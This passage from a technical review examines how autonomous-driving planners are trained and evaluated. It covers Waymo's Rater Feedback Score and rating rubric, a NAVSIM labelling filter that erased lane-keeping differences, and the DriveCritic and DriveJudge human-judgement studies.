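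The fourth row is the only result among these systems from DPO on pairs derived from human ratings. Training on the VLM's pairs gave better results on RFS but worse results on distance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the VLM's pairs provided more information about what to avoid, because there were eleven per scene and only three from the human ratings. That is plausible, but because the number of pairs differed, the test can't show that the VLM judges a given pair better than people do.

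The trajectories the VLM selected were 8% closer to the top-rated human choice than the driving model's most probable trajectories, but their average RFS was only slightly higher (7.30 versus 7.23). The researchers attribute the small difference in RFS to the metric, which stops adding points once a plan is close enough to a rated trajectory. They don't report repeating the training with randomly chosen trajectories, which would show how much of the later gain depended on the VLM's selections.

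A VLM's label reflects human judgement less directly than a person's label does. The model learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it about driving, but no person compared these twelve trajectories and chose one. Labelling ten times as many scenes with the same VLM would describe that model's tendencies more precisely, but any bias it has, about cyclists for example, would appear in the new labels too. Checking for such bias requires the human ratings in the test set.

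### The case for labels without people

The strongest practical argument against human labels is scale. DriveDPO trained on about 103,000 scenes for ten passes, with fresh trajectories from the changing planner each time, so it needed about a million pairs. Helou and colleagues collected about 24 answers per pair in their crowd study. At that rate, labeling DriveDPO's pairs would take about 25 million answers, roughly 600 times as many as that study collected. Even one answer per pair would require about a million answers, and people would have to give them during training.

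Rules also label collisions consistently. In the 2018 batch study, two of ten participants seemed to accept some collisions, possibly because they misread the animation. A program avoids that mistake because it works directly from the vehicles' positions. If engineers find a fault in the rule, they can correct it and relabel everything, which they can't do with mistaken human answers.

Because rules are consistent, they are a good way to teach a planner what engineers already know they want, such as staying on the road. The case for using them is much weaker where people disagree with the rule or the rule leaves something out, because the error then recurs in every scene it affects.

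### An evaluation rule that changed the training labels

*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such error through the training of GTRS-Dense, a planner that scores 16,384 candidate trajectories in every scene. The planner learns from a file that labels each candidate separately on each rule, such as lane keeping, rather than from preference pairs. But any pairs built from these labels would inherit their faults.

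The fault comes from the human-reference filter in EPDMS, which removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene. The program that wrote the training labels also applied this filter, so when the human driver failed the lane-keeping check, it marked all 16,384 candidates as passing that check, including those that drifted far across the road.

Guo and colleagues reran the labelling program with the filter off and compared the two sets of labels in all 103,288 training scenes. In 10.9% of the scenes, the filter erased a difference between candidates that training would otherwise have used. Lane keeping accounted for about three-quarters of these cases. In the typical case, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates failed without the filter, and all of them passed with it.

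Only 9% of the excused trajectories stayed within half a metre of the human driver's path throughout. Typically, they strayed up to 6.1 m from the centre of the route, compared with 1.4 m for the human driver. This did less harm than one might expect, because 82% of the excused trajectories also failed another check, most often by leaving the drivable area. When Guo and colleagues combined each set of labels roughly as the planner combines its predictions, the two sets shared at least one best trajectory in 99% of scenes.

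The planner had nonetheless learned less about lane keeping in scenes where the filter applied. On held-out scenes, the researchers measured how often the planner ranked a candidate that kept its lane above one that didn't. It did so 71% of the time in the typical scene where the filter applied (95% interval 68% to 72%), compared with 98% in other scenes with a similar number of failing candidates. Scenes where a human driver leaves the lane may be harder, so the researchers ran the same kind of test on the drivable-area rule, which the filter had never affected. Most of the gap remained after they adjusted for this difference in difficulty.

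#### Retraining with the original labels

To see whether the labels affected the driving, Guo and colleagues continued the planner's training for 300 steps, once with the published labels and once with the unfiltered ones. They repeated this with three random seeds and gave both versions the same scenes in the same order. They then scored the planners on 12,146 test scenes with the filter off. These are the changes in points from using unfiltered labels, with 95% intervals:

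| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, where the human driver failed a check | +2.5 (1.3 to 3.8) | +3.5 (2.0 to 5.1) | +3.4 (2.1 to 4.7) |
| Lane keeping, other scenes | +0.7 (0.4 to 0.9) | +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | +0.6 (0.3 to 1.0) |
| Agreement between successive plans, where the human driver failed a check | −7.6 (−10.0 to −5.3) | −6.4 (−8.8 to −3.9) | −6.3 (−8.8 to −3.8) |
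| Agreement between successive plans, other scenes | −1.9 (−2.6 to −1.1) | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.1) | −2.1 (−2.7 to −1.5) |
| EPDMS, all scenes | −0.25 (−0.53 to 0.04) | −0.21 (−0.43 to 0.01) | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.36) |

The planner kept its lane better, especially in the scenes where the filter had applied, but its plans changed more from one moment to the next. Both effects remained after 530 steps. The overall EPDMS showed no clear difference, but that would be expected even if both effects are real. Lane keeping and agreement between plans each have a weight of 2 out of 16 in the average, so together these changes would move the total by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, too little for the test to detect.

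When scoring used the filter, planners trained on the published labels scored slightly higher in only two of the three seeds, although training on filtered labels might well give a planner a small advantage under a filtered score. After 530 steps, they were ahead in all three seeds, by 0.05 to 0.37 points, but the results were too uncertain to confirm a real difference.

When the human driver had failed a rule such as lane keeping in a scene, Guo and colleagues also tried leaving that rule out of the training for that scene. This seems closer to the filter's purpose, since being unable to apply a rule to a scene is no reason to label everything in it acceptable. After 300 steps, lane keeping was 0.2 to 0.3 points better across all scenes than with the published labels, but after 530 steps the benefit was no longer clear.

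They also found that rule-made labels can depend on the processor used to compute them. When they ran the same labelling code on a newer type of Intel processor, it failed to reproduce the full set of labels in any of 4,992 scenes, and about half the entries changed in the typical scene. The cause was a numerical library that used a different routine on the newer chip. When they forced it to use the old routine, the labels matched in all but one scene. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same rule to the same scenes and train on very different labels without noticing.

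The experiment retrained only one planner, which had already learned from filtered labels, so training from scratch could produce larger or smaller effects. All the measures were also hand-written, and nobody has asked passengers whether they prefer the planner that keeps its lane better or the one that changes its plans less.

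## Waymo's human ratings of trajectories in rare situations

The Rater Feedback Score, the main test for VL-DPO, comes from a public dataset that the self-driving company Waymo released in 2025. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's 4,021 recorded segments, each 20 seconds long and chosen because it contains something unusual, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter.

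Existing measures work poorly in such scenes. ADE compares a plan with a single trajectory, but braking and swerving may both be reasonable responses to a falling scooter. PDMS depends on knowing how everything around the car will move, which is hard to annotate for a flock of birds. Waymo therefore had people rate several trajectories in each scene.

To find the scenes, Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's driving logs with hand-written rules and a multimodal language model. They sorted the results into eleven categories, such as construction, cyclists and vehicles cutting in. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30% of them, which leaves 0.03% of the original driving. (Waymo's page for the accompanying competition gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

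The dataset has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. A planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It must return the car's positions for the next five seconds. Waymo has published the ratings for the validation segments but keeps those for the test segments hidden so it can score submissions itself.

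### From a recording to three rated trajectories

Each rated scene goes through five steps:

1. A labeller watches the whole segment and picks the critical moment, when the event has become visible and the car has to make a decision.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories that start at that moment.
3. A program groups these by speed, acceleration and lane changes. It then samples from the groups, typically taking the leftmost, middle and rightmost trajectories, and usually ends up with fewer than twelve.
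4. Trained raters choose three of the remaining trajectories. At least one has to be good driving, and the other two should show different responses, which may be worse.
5. The raters give each of the three a score from 0 to 10.

The best trajectory in every scene scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

Waymo told labellers to pick a frame in which the recorded car had already begun to respond, to avoid a bias from its earlier motion. But the planner also receives the car's motion up to that frame. If the car has just started to brake, this input suggests that braking is the right response, so the test reveals less about whether the planner would have detected the danger by itself.

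The raters know more than a driver could, because their software lets them move through the scene and see how each candidate trajectory would interact with what other road users later did. If the recording shows that a child standing at the kerb stayed there, a rater may consider it needless to slow down, although a careful driver would have done so. A good decision can therefore look like a fault, which is the reverse of the earlier problem of overtaking on a blind bend. The published rubric has no instruction to disregard what happened later. The other road users also follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so a rater has to guess whether a driver behind would have braked in time.

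### The rubric as a hand-written cost

Raters don't simply choose a number that feels right. Every trajectory starts with 10 points, and they deduct points for faults of five kinds:

| Kind of fault | Examples | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, a near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, failing to make way for an ambulance | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
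| Braking | Sudden, needless or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, changing lanes for no reason | 1 |

Deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a trajectory combines several faults. Apart from that extra deduction, the rubric is a weighted sum like the ones in the simulator studies:

score = 10 − 2 × (safety + legality + reaction faults) − (braking + efficiency faults)

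Those studies used formulas to measure the features and people's answers to set the weights, whereas Waymo has people judge the features and uses a rubric to set the weights. Raters are useful in unusual scenes because no formula could reliably determine whether a car reacted to a flock of birds in time. They can also decide that a car was not at fault for putting two wheels on the verge to avoid a crash. But they have little say in how much efficiency to give up for safety, which is the kind of trade-off that trajectory comparisons were meant to reveal.

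Applied literally, the rubric gives some odd results:

| Trajectory | Faults | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes a little harder than it needs to | Braking | 9 |
| Brakes for no reason, then hesitates | Braking, efficiency | 8 |
| Narrowly misses a cyclist | Safety | 8 |
| Reacts late and hits a car | Safety, reaction time | 6 |
| Has one fault of every kind | All five | 2 |

One safety fault deducts as many points as two minor ones, so the car that narrowly misses a cyclist gets the same score as the car that brakes and hesitates. If people compared these two trajectories, almost all would surely prefer the hesitant car. The standard deduction is also the same for a near miss and a collision. The car that reacts late and hits another gets a 6, which is supposed to be the minimum score for safe driving.

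Raters probably wouldn't leave a crash at 6, and the extra deductions let them lower it. But they may make those deductions only when there are several faults, so a collision with no other fault would stay at 8. The extra deductions also have no fixed size. If raters rely on them to push crashes to the bottom of the scale, the most important part of the score depends on a judgement the rubric doesn't describe.

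### How the Rater Feedback Score works

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) uses the ratings to score new plans. It compares a plan with the three rated trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated position has a rectangle around it called the trust region, and a plan inside it receives that trajectory's full rating.

The size of the rectangle depends on the speed at which the rated trajectory starts. The limits are smallest up to 1.4 m/s, reach their full size at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h), and grow in a straight line in between:

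| Starting speed | Sideways limit at 3 s | Sideways limit at 5 s | Lengthwise limit at 3 s | Lengthwise limit at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.9 m | 2.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 6.2 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.35 m | 3.0 m | 5.4 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.0 m | 1.8 m | 4.0 m | 7.2 m |

Outside the rectangle, the score falls quickly. Divide the plan's sideways error by the sideways limit and its lengthwise error by the lengthwise limit, and call the larger result d. Then

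score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

If d is 1 or less, the exponent is 0 and the plan keeps the whole rating. At twice the limit, it keeps a tenth. Xu and colleagues calculate this for all three rated trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds, take the highest result at each time, and average the two. If the average is below 4, they raise it to 4.

Suppose the car starts at 11 m/s or more, and a plan exactly matches a trajectory rated 10 at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds, the plan's lengthwise position is still correct, but it is 2.7 m to the side of that trajectory. The other two rated trajectories are too far away to matter.

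- At 3 seconds, d = 0, so the score is 10.
- At 5 seconds, d = 2.7 / 1.8 = 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.16.
- The average is (10 + 3.16) / 2 = 6.58, and the floor of 4 doesn't apply.

This plan loses 3.42 points for being 0.9 m beyond the limit. A rater following the rubric would deduct only 3 points for a near miss and needless braking together. But no rater has seen the plan, so it may have no faults.

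#### Two versions of the rule

The official competition page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, describes the calculation a little differently. In that description, the calculation matches the plan with the closest rated trajectory instead of the one that gives the highest score, and assigns the floor of 4 to plans outside the trust regions. *NTR* (2026), which presents a planner tested on this benchmark, applies the floor separately at each moment. The plan in the example would then score 10 and 4, an average of 7.

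The choice of trajectory can matter even more. Suppose one trajectory stops before a pedestrian crossing and is rated 9, while another ends 6 m further along, on the crossing, and is rated 4. A plan ends 4 m beyond the first and 2 m short of the second. At full speed, the lengthwise limit at 5 seconds is 7.2 m, so the plan is inside both trust regions. At that moment it scores 9 under the paper's rule and 4 under the competition page's rule.

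Waymo scores every test submission itself, so this ambiguity shouldn't affect the order of the leaderboard. It could affect scores that researchers calculate themselves on the validation scenes.

#### What happens inside and outside the trust region

Waymo made the lengthwise limits generous because cameras measure distance imprecisely, so a plan can end 7 m beyond a trajectory rated 10 and still receive 10 points, even if a pedestrian is standing in those 7 m. In Shang and colleagues' example of an emergency stop, stopping 2 m short and 2 m too far can both earn full marks. The score also doesn't depend on where the car is at other moments, so a plan could clip a cyclist at 1.5 seconds without losing points if the car is back in place by 3 seconds.

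Outside the trust regions, the floor hides differences between bad plans. A plan that exactly follows a crashing trajectory rated 1 gets 4, and so does a plan that turns right where every rated trajectory turns left. A sensible manoeuvre that no rater scored can also get 4.

Because of the floor, rare disasters lower the average only slightly. For example, one planner might score 4 in scenes where it crashes and 10 in all others, while another never crashes but brakes needlessly in every scene and scores 9. If the crashes are spread evenly across the categories, the first planner has the higher average as long as it crashes in fewer than one scene in six.

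### How well RFS tracks good driving

Xu and colleagues first checked that RFS rises when it should. They started with a simple planner and added training on the new dataset, more cameras, and repeated sampling of its answer. RFS rose with each addition, from 7.14 to 7.22, 7.30 and 7.39. They expected all three changes to help, so the result is reassuring, but nobody independently checked that the driving had improved.

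For 19 planners submitted to the leaderboard, they also compared RFS with ADE measured from the top-rated trajectory, and found only a mild link. WayNet had one of the best ADEs but a much lower RFS than most, while HMVLM had a worse ADE than many but one of the highest RFSs. Xu and colleagues conclude that ADE isn't enough. The two metrics measure different things, but we can't tell from their disagreement which one is closer to people's opinion of the driving.

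The supplement to *WOD-E2E* describes a more direct test, in which the ego vehicle followed rated trajectories in Waymax, a driving simulator, while other road users reacted to it. The researchers scored the results with closed-loop metrics, including collisions, leaving the road, progress and driving the wrong way. The trajectory with the best RFS was also the best by these metrics 82% of the time, compared with 51% for ADE. If each scene had three trajectories, guessing would be right a third of the time.

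This is good evidence that RFS picks better trajectories than ADE does, at least by the simulator's standards. But it may be weak evidence about the trust regions, the decay or the floor. If the ego vehicle followed the same trajectories that the raters had scored, as the description suggests, each trajectory's RFS was its rating or close to it. The test would then show that the raters' scores agree with the simulator, but not that RFS works for plans some distance from a rated trajectory.

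The closed-loop metrics are hand-written too, and one of them penalises leaving the road, although the researchers criticise PDMS for penalising cars that do so to avoid a collision. If a rater correctly approves of such a manoeuvre, the simulator may score another trajectory higher, and the test then counts the disagreement against RFS. The 18% of cases in which RFS and the simulator disagreed could therefore include both the raters' mistakes and the exceptions that made Waymo want human ratings. Examining those cases would be more informative than raising the 82% agreement rate.

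Agreement with a closed-loop score also doesn't favour RFS over PDMS. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares results for eight planners on NAVSIM and the Bench2Drive simulator. PDMS had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator's driving score, while distance errors had no significant correlation with it. The 0.90 and the 82% aren't comparable, because the scenes and the type of test differ. The case for RFS rests on scenes that hand-written closed-loop scores can't represent, and a simulator that tracks only labelled road users can't test it on those scenes either.

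### Training planners on the score

*Poutine* won the 2025 competition with an RFS of 7.986. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) took a vision-language model with three billion parameters and trained it to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours from Waymo's dataset, along with automatically written explanations. They then trained it with GRPO on the 479 rated validation scenes, using RFS as the reward and eight proposed trajectories per scene.

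Most of the improvement came from imitation. On the validation scenes, the original language model scored 5.59, and after the imitation stage it scored 8.12. Imitating only Japanese driving raised the score to 7.74. On the hidden test, training on the ratings raised the score from 7.91 to 7.99, but the model had already beaten every other team's submission without this training.

Xu and colleagues compare Poutine with AutoVLA, which scored 7.556 and also used GRPO, but with ADE as the reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning works better when the reward matches the final measure. That is probably true, but the two planners also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about a scene. Training on RFS can explain only about 0.08 of the 0.43-point difference in their scores.

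The test ratings were hidden, so Poutine's gain shows that what it learned from 479 scenes carried over to new ones. But the reward and the test used the same measure, as with DriveDPO and PDMS, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the new driving. A simple check would be to have raters compare pairs of plans from before and after this training, without knowing which was which.

#### Why the recorded driving scores only 8.13

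Rowe and colleagues also calculated the RFS of the trajectories that Waymo's own cars followed in the validation scenes, with either a person or software driving. It was 8.13, almost the same as their planner's score after imitation.

This driving falls almost two points short of the maximum, either because the recorded car made mistakes that a rater would penalise or because it drove well along a path that wasn't among the three rated trajectories. RFS can't separate these two cases, but having people rate the recorded trajectories would. Any trajectory they rated well above its RFS would be good driving that the references missed.

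Some planners now score higher than the recorded driving on the validation scenes. *SWIFT* (2026) reports 8.27 for a planner fine-tuned on Waymo's data. The higher score might mean the planner makes better decisions in rare situations than the recorded cars did. It might also be because the references came from a motion-prediction model, and a planner trained to produce likely trajectories may land near them more often than a real car does.

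Test scores have generally been lower. SWIFT fell to 8.005 and Poutine's imitation stage to 7.91. This may be partly because the test set includes cities that don't appear in the other two sets. The recorded driving has no published test score, so it isn't clear whether any planner has outscored it on the test set.

### Leaderboard results since the competition

Waymo closed the competition on 22 May 2025 but kept the leaderboard open for benchmarking. Teams may submit test results only six times every 30 days, which limits how far they can tune a planner to the hidden ratings.

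Progress since then has been slow. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.060 with two billion parameters and 8.079 with four billion. Like Poutine, it uses RFS on the 479 rated scenes as a reward. The highest published result is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Two planners from November 2026 scored lower. SWIFT reached 8.005, and *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86, the best result in its comparison among methods that don't use reinforcement learning.

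Seo and Joa used the planner Alpamayo 1.5 without retraining it. The planner writes out its reasoning before it produces a trajectory, and they noticed that this reasoning can make the trajectory worse, for instance when it includes a lane change that the road doesn't allow. Their method adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the trajectory at each of ten steps. They trained the controller that makes these adjustments on 120 of the rated scenes. On the other 358, it raised the RFS from 8.24 to 8.30. The unmodified planner was trained with different cameras on a different vehicle, but it already scored very well once they had converted its inputs and outputs.

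The best score has risen by 0.149, from Poutine's 7.986 to Seo and Joa's 8.135. Under the rubric, removing about one minor fault in every seven scenes would produce this gain, and so would raising one scene in forty from the floor of 4 to a full 10. The first change would make the car drive slightly more smoothly, while the second could mean that it stopped causing crashes in dozens of test scenes. The overall score doesn't show which happened.

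Smaller gaps may be mostly chance. If scores vary by about 2 points from scene to scene, an average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, before allowing for the equal weight Waymo gives each category regardless of its size. The 0.019-point gap between the two DriveMA models is well within that range. The smaller model even scored higher on Spotlight, a category of specially selected difficult scenes, with 7.25 against 7.17. Both Spotlight scores are more than 0.8 points below the models' overall scores, so the overall scores also overstate performance in the hardest scenes.

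### Cost, meaning and the three references

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) accept that RFS is better than ADE at allowing for different ways of driving, but they criticise the cost of the ratings and the lack of a public rubric. They point out that without a rubric, nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

Waymo has since published a rubric that partly explains the scores. An 8 means one major fault or two minor ones, and a 7 typically means one of each. The score still doesn't identify the fault, so an 8 could mean a near miss or a slow, jerky drive. To tell whether a planner was unsafe or merely timid, a researcher would need the separate deductions for each trajectory. Publishing those would also let others weight the same judgements differently, for example by deducting 20 points for a collision, without asking the raters again.

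Xu and colleagues don't report how often two raters gave the same trajectory the same score, so it is also unclear how consistently raters apply the rubric. A score of 7 could reflect general agreement or an average of very different views. The crowd study by Helou and colleagues, by contrast, had enough answers per pair to show where opinions were divided.

Publishing the rubric doesn't reduce the cost of collecting ratings. Waymo's raters scored three trajectories in each of 1,984 validation and test scenes, for a total of 5,952 ratings, but only the 1,437 for the validation scenes are public. Teams that want to train on human ratings therefore have to use the same scenes that others use for evaluation, so validation scores from before and after such training aren't comparable. Rowe and colleagues set aside 63 of these scenes to check their method, and Seo and Joa set aside 358.

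The dependence on three references is harder to fix. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, group RFS with ADE as a measure of similarity to expert trajectories that assumes a fixed correct solution. That is too harsh, since RFS can give high marks to two quite different responses in the same scene, but they are right that a plan gets its points by resembling a reference. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the rated trajectories either stay in the lane or change lanes, and the planner drives fast through the space between them. The plan may well be dangerous, but it gets only 4 points because it is far from the references, and a careful plan in the same place would also get 4.

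The raters could choose only from the dozen or so candidate trajectories that the motion-prediction model produced. This limitation is worse in rare situations, where an unusual response is most likely to be right. If no candidate pulled onto the verge to let an ambulance through, no planner could receive full credit for doing so.

More references would help. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) provides reference trajectories for multiple possible manoeuvres in a later dataset of 1,000 rare scenarios. The references also include specific kinds of bad driving, such as going at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction, and each kind has its own score, which makes a low score easier to interpret. Unlike RFS, this paper's score also drops to zero if a plan doesn't fit the car's earlier motion. On Bench2Drive scenes, it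 had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulator's driving score, compared with −0.45 for distance from the expert trajectory. However, the researchers chose the score for each kind of driving, so the trade-offs between them are again set by hand.

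## Human comparisons against the NAVSIM driving score

The Rater Feedback Score needs new human ratings for every scene added to it. EPDMS, the hand-written NAVSIM score, needs none, but it applies the same thresholds everywhere. A passenger might want the car to move over for a stopped van, yet dislike the same movement on an empty road. Two projects involving NVIDIA researchers used human judgements to find errors in EPDMS and to build an alternative that takes the scene into account. *DriveCritic* used one annotator's comparisons of pairs of trajectories, while *DriveJudge* asked annotators whether single stretches of driving were reasonable.

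### What human drivers score

Song and colleagues began by scoring NAVSIM's recorded human drivers as if they were planners. On the test split, the drivers averaged 0.90 out of 1. The last column, worked out from the published averages, shows roughly where the missing 0.10 went:

| Term | Human average | Loss in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Ego progress | 0.87 | 0.041 |
| Traffic lights | 0.97 | 0.028 |
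| Lane keeping | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Extended comfort | 0.90 | 0.013 |
| History comfort | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| Collisions, drivable area, direction, time to collision | 1.00 | about 0 |

The two scores of 0.87 mean different things. Lane keeping is scored pass or fail, so the drivers failed it in 13% of scenes. Progress is scored as a fraction, so the same average could come from nearly every driver going a little slower than a full score requires.

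A car fails the lane rule if it stays more than 0.5 m off centre for about two seconds, so it can fail without leaving its lane. For example, a 1.9 m wide car that is 0.6 m off centre in a 3.5 m wide lane is still 0.2 m inside the nearer line.

The progress rule compares the driver with PDM-Closed. If PDM-Closed could safely go 40 m in four seconds and the driver goes 30 m, the score is 0.75. A driver who slows down out of courtesy, or because a parked van hides the pavement, therefore loses points. According to the original benchmark paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), the scorer discards low ratios when the possible distance is under 5 m. Over such a short distance, a few centimetres would change the ratio too much.

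Song and colleagues argue that a score matching expert judgement would give the human driving full marks, because trained operators drove these cars. That standard is too strict, since trained drivers also make mistakes and can be slower than necessary. But in the low-scoring scenes, the researchers often found sensible driving, such as moving over for an obstacle or holding back out of caution. They judged lane keeping and progress to be the two rules most likely to mislead.

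### Pairs drawn from the doubtful scenes

The DriveCritic dataset contains 5,730 pairs of trajectories. One trajectory in every pair is what the human driver did, and the other comes from a large fixed menu. Song and colleagues selected the pairs by their scores:

| Kind of pair | Recorded driver | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lane against progress | Fails lane keeping, progress at least 0.88 | Keeps its lane, progress lower by at least 0.2 |
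| Mirror pair | Keeps the lane, progress at most 0.75 | Fails lane keeping, progress higher by at least 0.2 |
| Progress only | Progress at most 0.75 | Progress higher by at least 0.2 |

All the other subscores are perfect for both trajectories. The mirror pairs were included because people nearly always preferred the recorded driver in the first kind of pair. Without the mirror pairs, a model could learn to choose whichever trajectory fails the lane rule.

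In one of the paper's examples, trajectory A briefly moves left to leave a safe gap, while trajectory B stays near the lane centre and makes needlessly little progress. EPDMS scores B higher because lane keeping counts as much as 40 percentage points of progress, so B comes out ahead whenever its progress is less than 40 points behind A's.

Of the 1,166 pairs in the test set, 663 involve lane keeping (including mirror pairs) and 503 differ only in progress. EPDMS matched the human label on 41.4% of all pairs, and the DriveCritic model, a VLM with seven billion parameters, matched it on 76.0%. The model's inputs are three camera images, a top-down picture of each trajectory, the car's speed and acceleration, and the lane-keeping and progress scores.

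### How much the 76% means

EPDMS's 41.4% accuracy is worse than chance, but only because Song and colleagues chose pairs on which they expected it to fail. In the progress-only pairs, everything else is equal, so EPDMS must always choose the faster trajectory. The annotator preferred the slower, recorded driver in 304 of these 503 pairs, so EPDMS was right in the other 199. Since it was right in 483 pairs overall, it must have been right in 284 of the 663 lane pairs, or 43%. In a random sample of trajectories, many pairs would differ in more obvious ways, such as one car crashing, and EPDMS would probably agree with people far more often.

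The human labels also come from one person, the paper's main author, who labelled the entire test set, refined a written guideline along the way, and dropped pairs that seemed too ambiguous. A later check made sure the labels followed the guideline. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between raters. The 76.0% therefore shows how well the model reproduces one expert's reading of the scenes, and other drivers might read them differently.

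Every pair includes the recorded driver's trajectory, and the annotator chose it in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78.2%. A program that always picked the recording would therefore beat DriveCritic. ADE, measured from the recording, would do this because the recording's distance from itself is zero. The comparison is unfair because DriveCritic isn't given the recording as a reference, and ADE would be little help in choosing between two new plans. But a model could still do well on this test mainly by recognising which trajectory looks like human driving.

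The annotator disagreed with the driver in the other 254 pairs, which are the ones whose answers couldn't have come from a recording. Only 55 of these were lane pairs. The other 199 concerned progress alone, and in those the annotator preferred a car that went faster than the driver had.

The training labels also push the model towards the recordings. Nobody compared the 4,564 training pairs by hand. For the 2,626 lane pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the recorded driver was better, which was true for 91.7% of lane pairs in the test set. They had GPT-5 label the 1,938 progress-only pairs, using instructions distilled from the guideline. It agreed with the annotator on 82% of the progress-only test pairs. If both rates carry over, about 88% of the training labels match what the annotator would have chosen.

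GPT-5 did much worse without those instructions, agreeing on only 55.2% of the whole test set under the general evaluation prompt. The two figures cover different pairs, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the judgement came from the written guideline. That guideline is also a hand-written rule, expressed in words instead of numbers.

DriveCritic's answer also depends somewhat on which trajectory comes first. When Song and colleagues swapped the order, the model kept its choice in 81.8% of pairs. In the rest, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy was 76.0% and 76.5% in the two orders, so it chose correctly both times in about 67% of pairs.

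The size of the improvement over EPDMS is also uncertain because Song and colleagues report different baseline scores on their project page. They give the same 76.0% for DriveCritic there, but 46.6% for EPDMS and 60.9% for GPT-5. This makes DriveCritic's lead over EPDMS 29.4 points on the page, compared with 34.6 points in the paper.

#### What the human-reference filter would change

EPDMS normally gives a planner full score on any rule on which the human driver scored 0 in the same scene. The DriveCritic baseline almost certainly left this filter out. Song and colleagues print the EPDMS formula without it and describe the subscores as raw. Their audit must also be unfiltered, because otherwise every human driver who failed lane keeping would have received full score for it. Guo and colleagues found that human drivers failed lane keeping in 9,982 of the 103,288 training scenes, or 9.7%,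 which matches the average lane-keeping score of 0.90 that Song and colleagues report for that split. With the filter, the human drivers' total score on the test split would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95.

The official software may have contributed to the omission. The benchmark's maintainers corrected the filter on 29 September 2025, shortly before DriveCritic appeared. *WA-JEPA* (2026), which reports planner scores under the corrected version, explains that the software now recalculates the penalties and the weighted average after applying the filter. Totals from the older software might not have correctly accounted for the excused violations.

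The filter matters a great deal for the pairs in which the driver failed lane keeping. Suppose the driver moves over for a van and makes 95% of the possible progress, while the alternative stays in its lane and makes 70%:

| Trajectory | EPDMS without the filter | EPDMS with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | (5 + 4.75 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.86 | (5 + 4.75 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.98 |
| Alternative | (5 + 3.5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.91 | 0.91 |

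With the filter, both trajectories get the full lane-keeping score, so the one with more progress scores higher overall. In this kind of pair, that is always the recorded driver's trajectory, which the annotator usually preferred. The filter has no effect on mirror pairs, where the driver kept the lane, or on progress-only pairs.

Song and colleagues don't give the number of mirror pairs, so the filtered result can only be estimated. If half of the 663 lane pairs were mirror pairs, and EPDMS's errors and the annotator's choices were spread evenly between mirror pairs and the rest, agreement would rise from 41% to about 55%. If a quarter were mirror pairs, it would rise to about 62%. It could not exceed 74%, because EPDMS would still be wrong on all 304 pairs in which the annotator preferred slower driving. The official score therefore handles context better than the baseline suggests, but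 only for lane keeping.

The filter also has an unfair advantage in this test, because it uses the recording, which is one of the two candidates. *WA-JEPA* notes that the filter doesn't apply to the artificial follow-up scenes in NAVSIM's harder test. Cao and colleagues report that the planner DrivoR passed lane keeping in 94.8% of that test's original scenes but only 56.0% of the follow-ups. The missing filter is probably not the main cause of the drop, because a follow-up can start up to 2 m to the side of where the human driver ended up.

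### DriveJudge: deciding which rules apply

Sun and colleagues kept the written rules and trained a VLM to decide which ones suit the scene. Their human data come from a public collection of over 300,000 driving clips, each 20 seconds long. They scored the recorded drivers with the EPDMS rules and asked annotators whether the driving in low-scoring segments followed reasonable practice for the situation. The annotators labelled 10,732 segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 two-second windows.

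Annotators judged each drive on its own rather than comparing it with another. Their judgements also give a rough check on the human-reference filter, which relies on the assumption that a driver who breaks a rule has a good reason. They found the driving reasonable in 84.7% of the windows, such as when a driver crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck. They found it unreasonable in the other 15.3%, such as when a driver stayed in the oncoming lane too long, cut a corner through the opposite lane, or crept too close to pedestrians. Cao and colleagues had warned that their filter might hide real failures, since people don't always drive safely. The 15.3% suggests that this risk is real, but it doesn't measure how often drivers break rules without good reason in NAVSIM, because the clips come from a different dataset.

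For each of seven rules, the VLM answers "Useful" or "Questionable". Write g = 1 if a rule applies and g = 0 if it doesn't, s for the trajectory's score on that rule, and w for the rule's weight. The full score is

score = ∏ (g·s + 1 − g) × (Σ g·w·s) / (Σ g·w)

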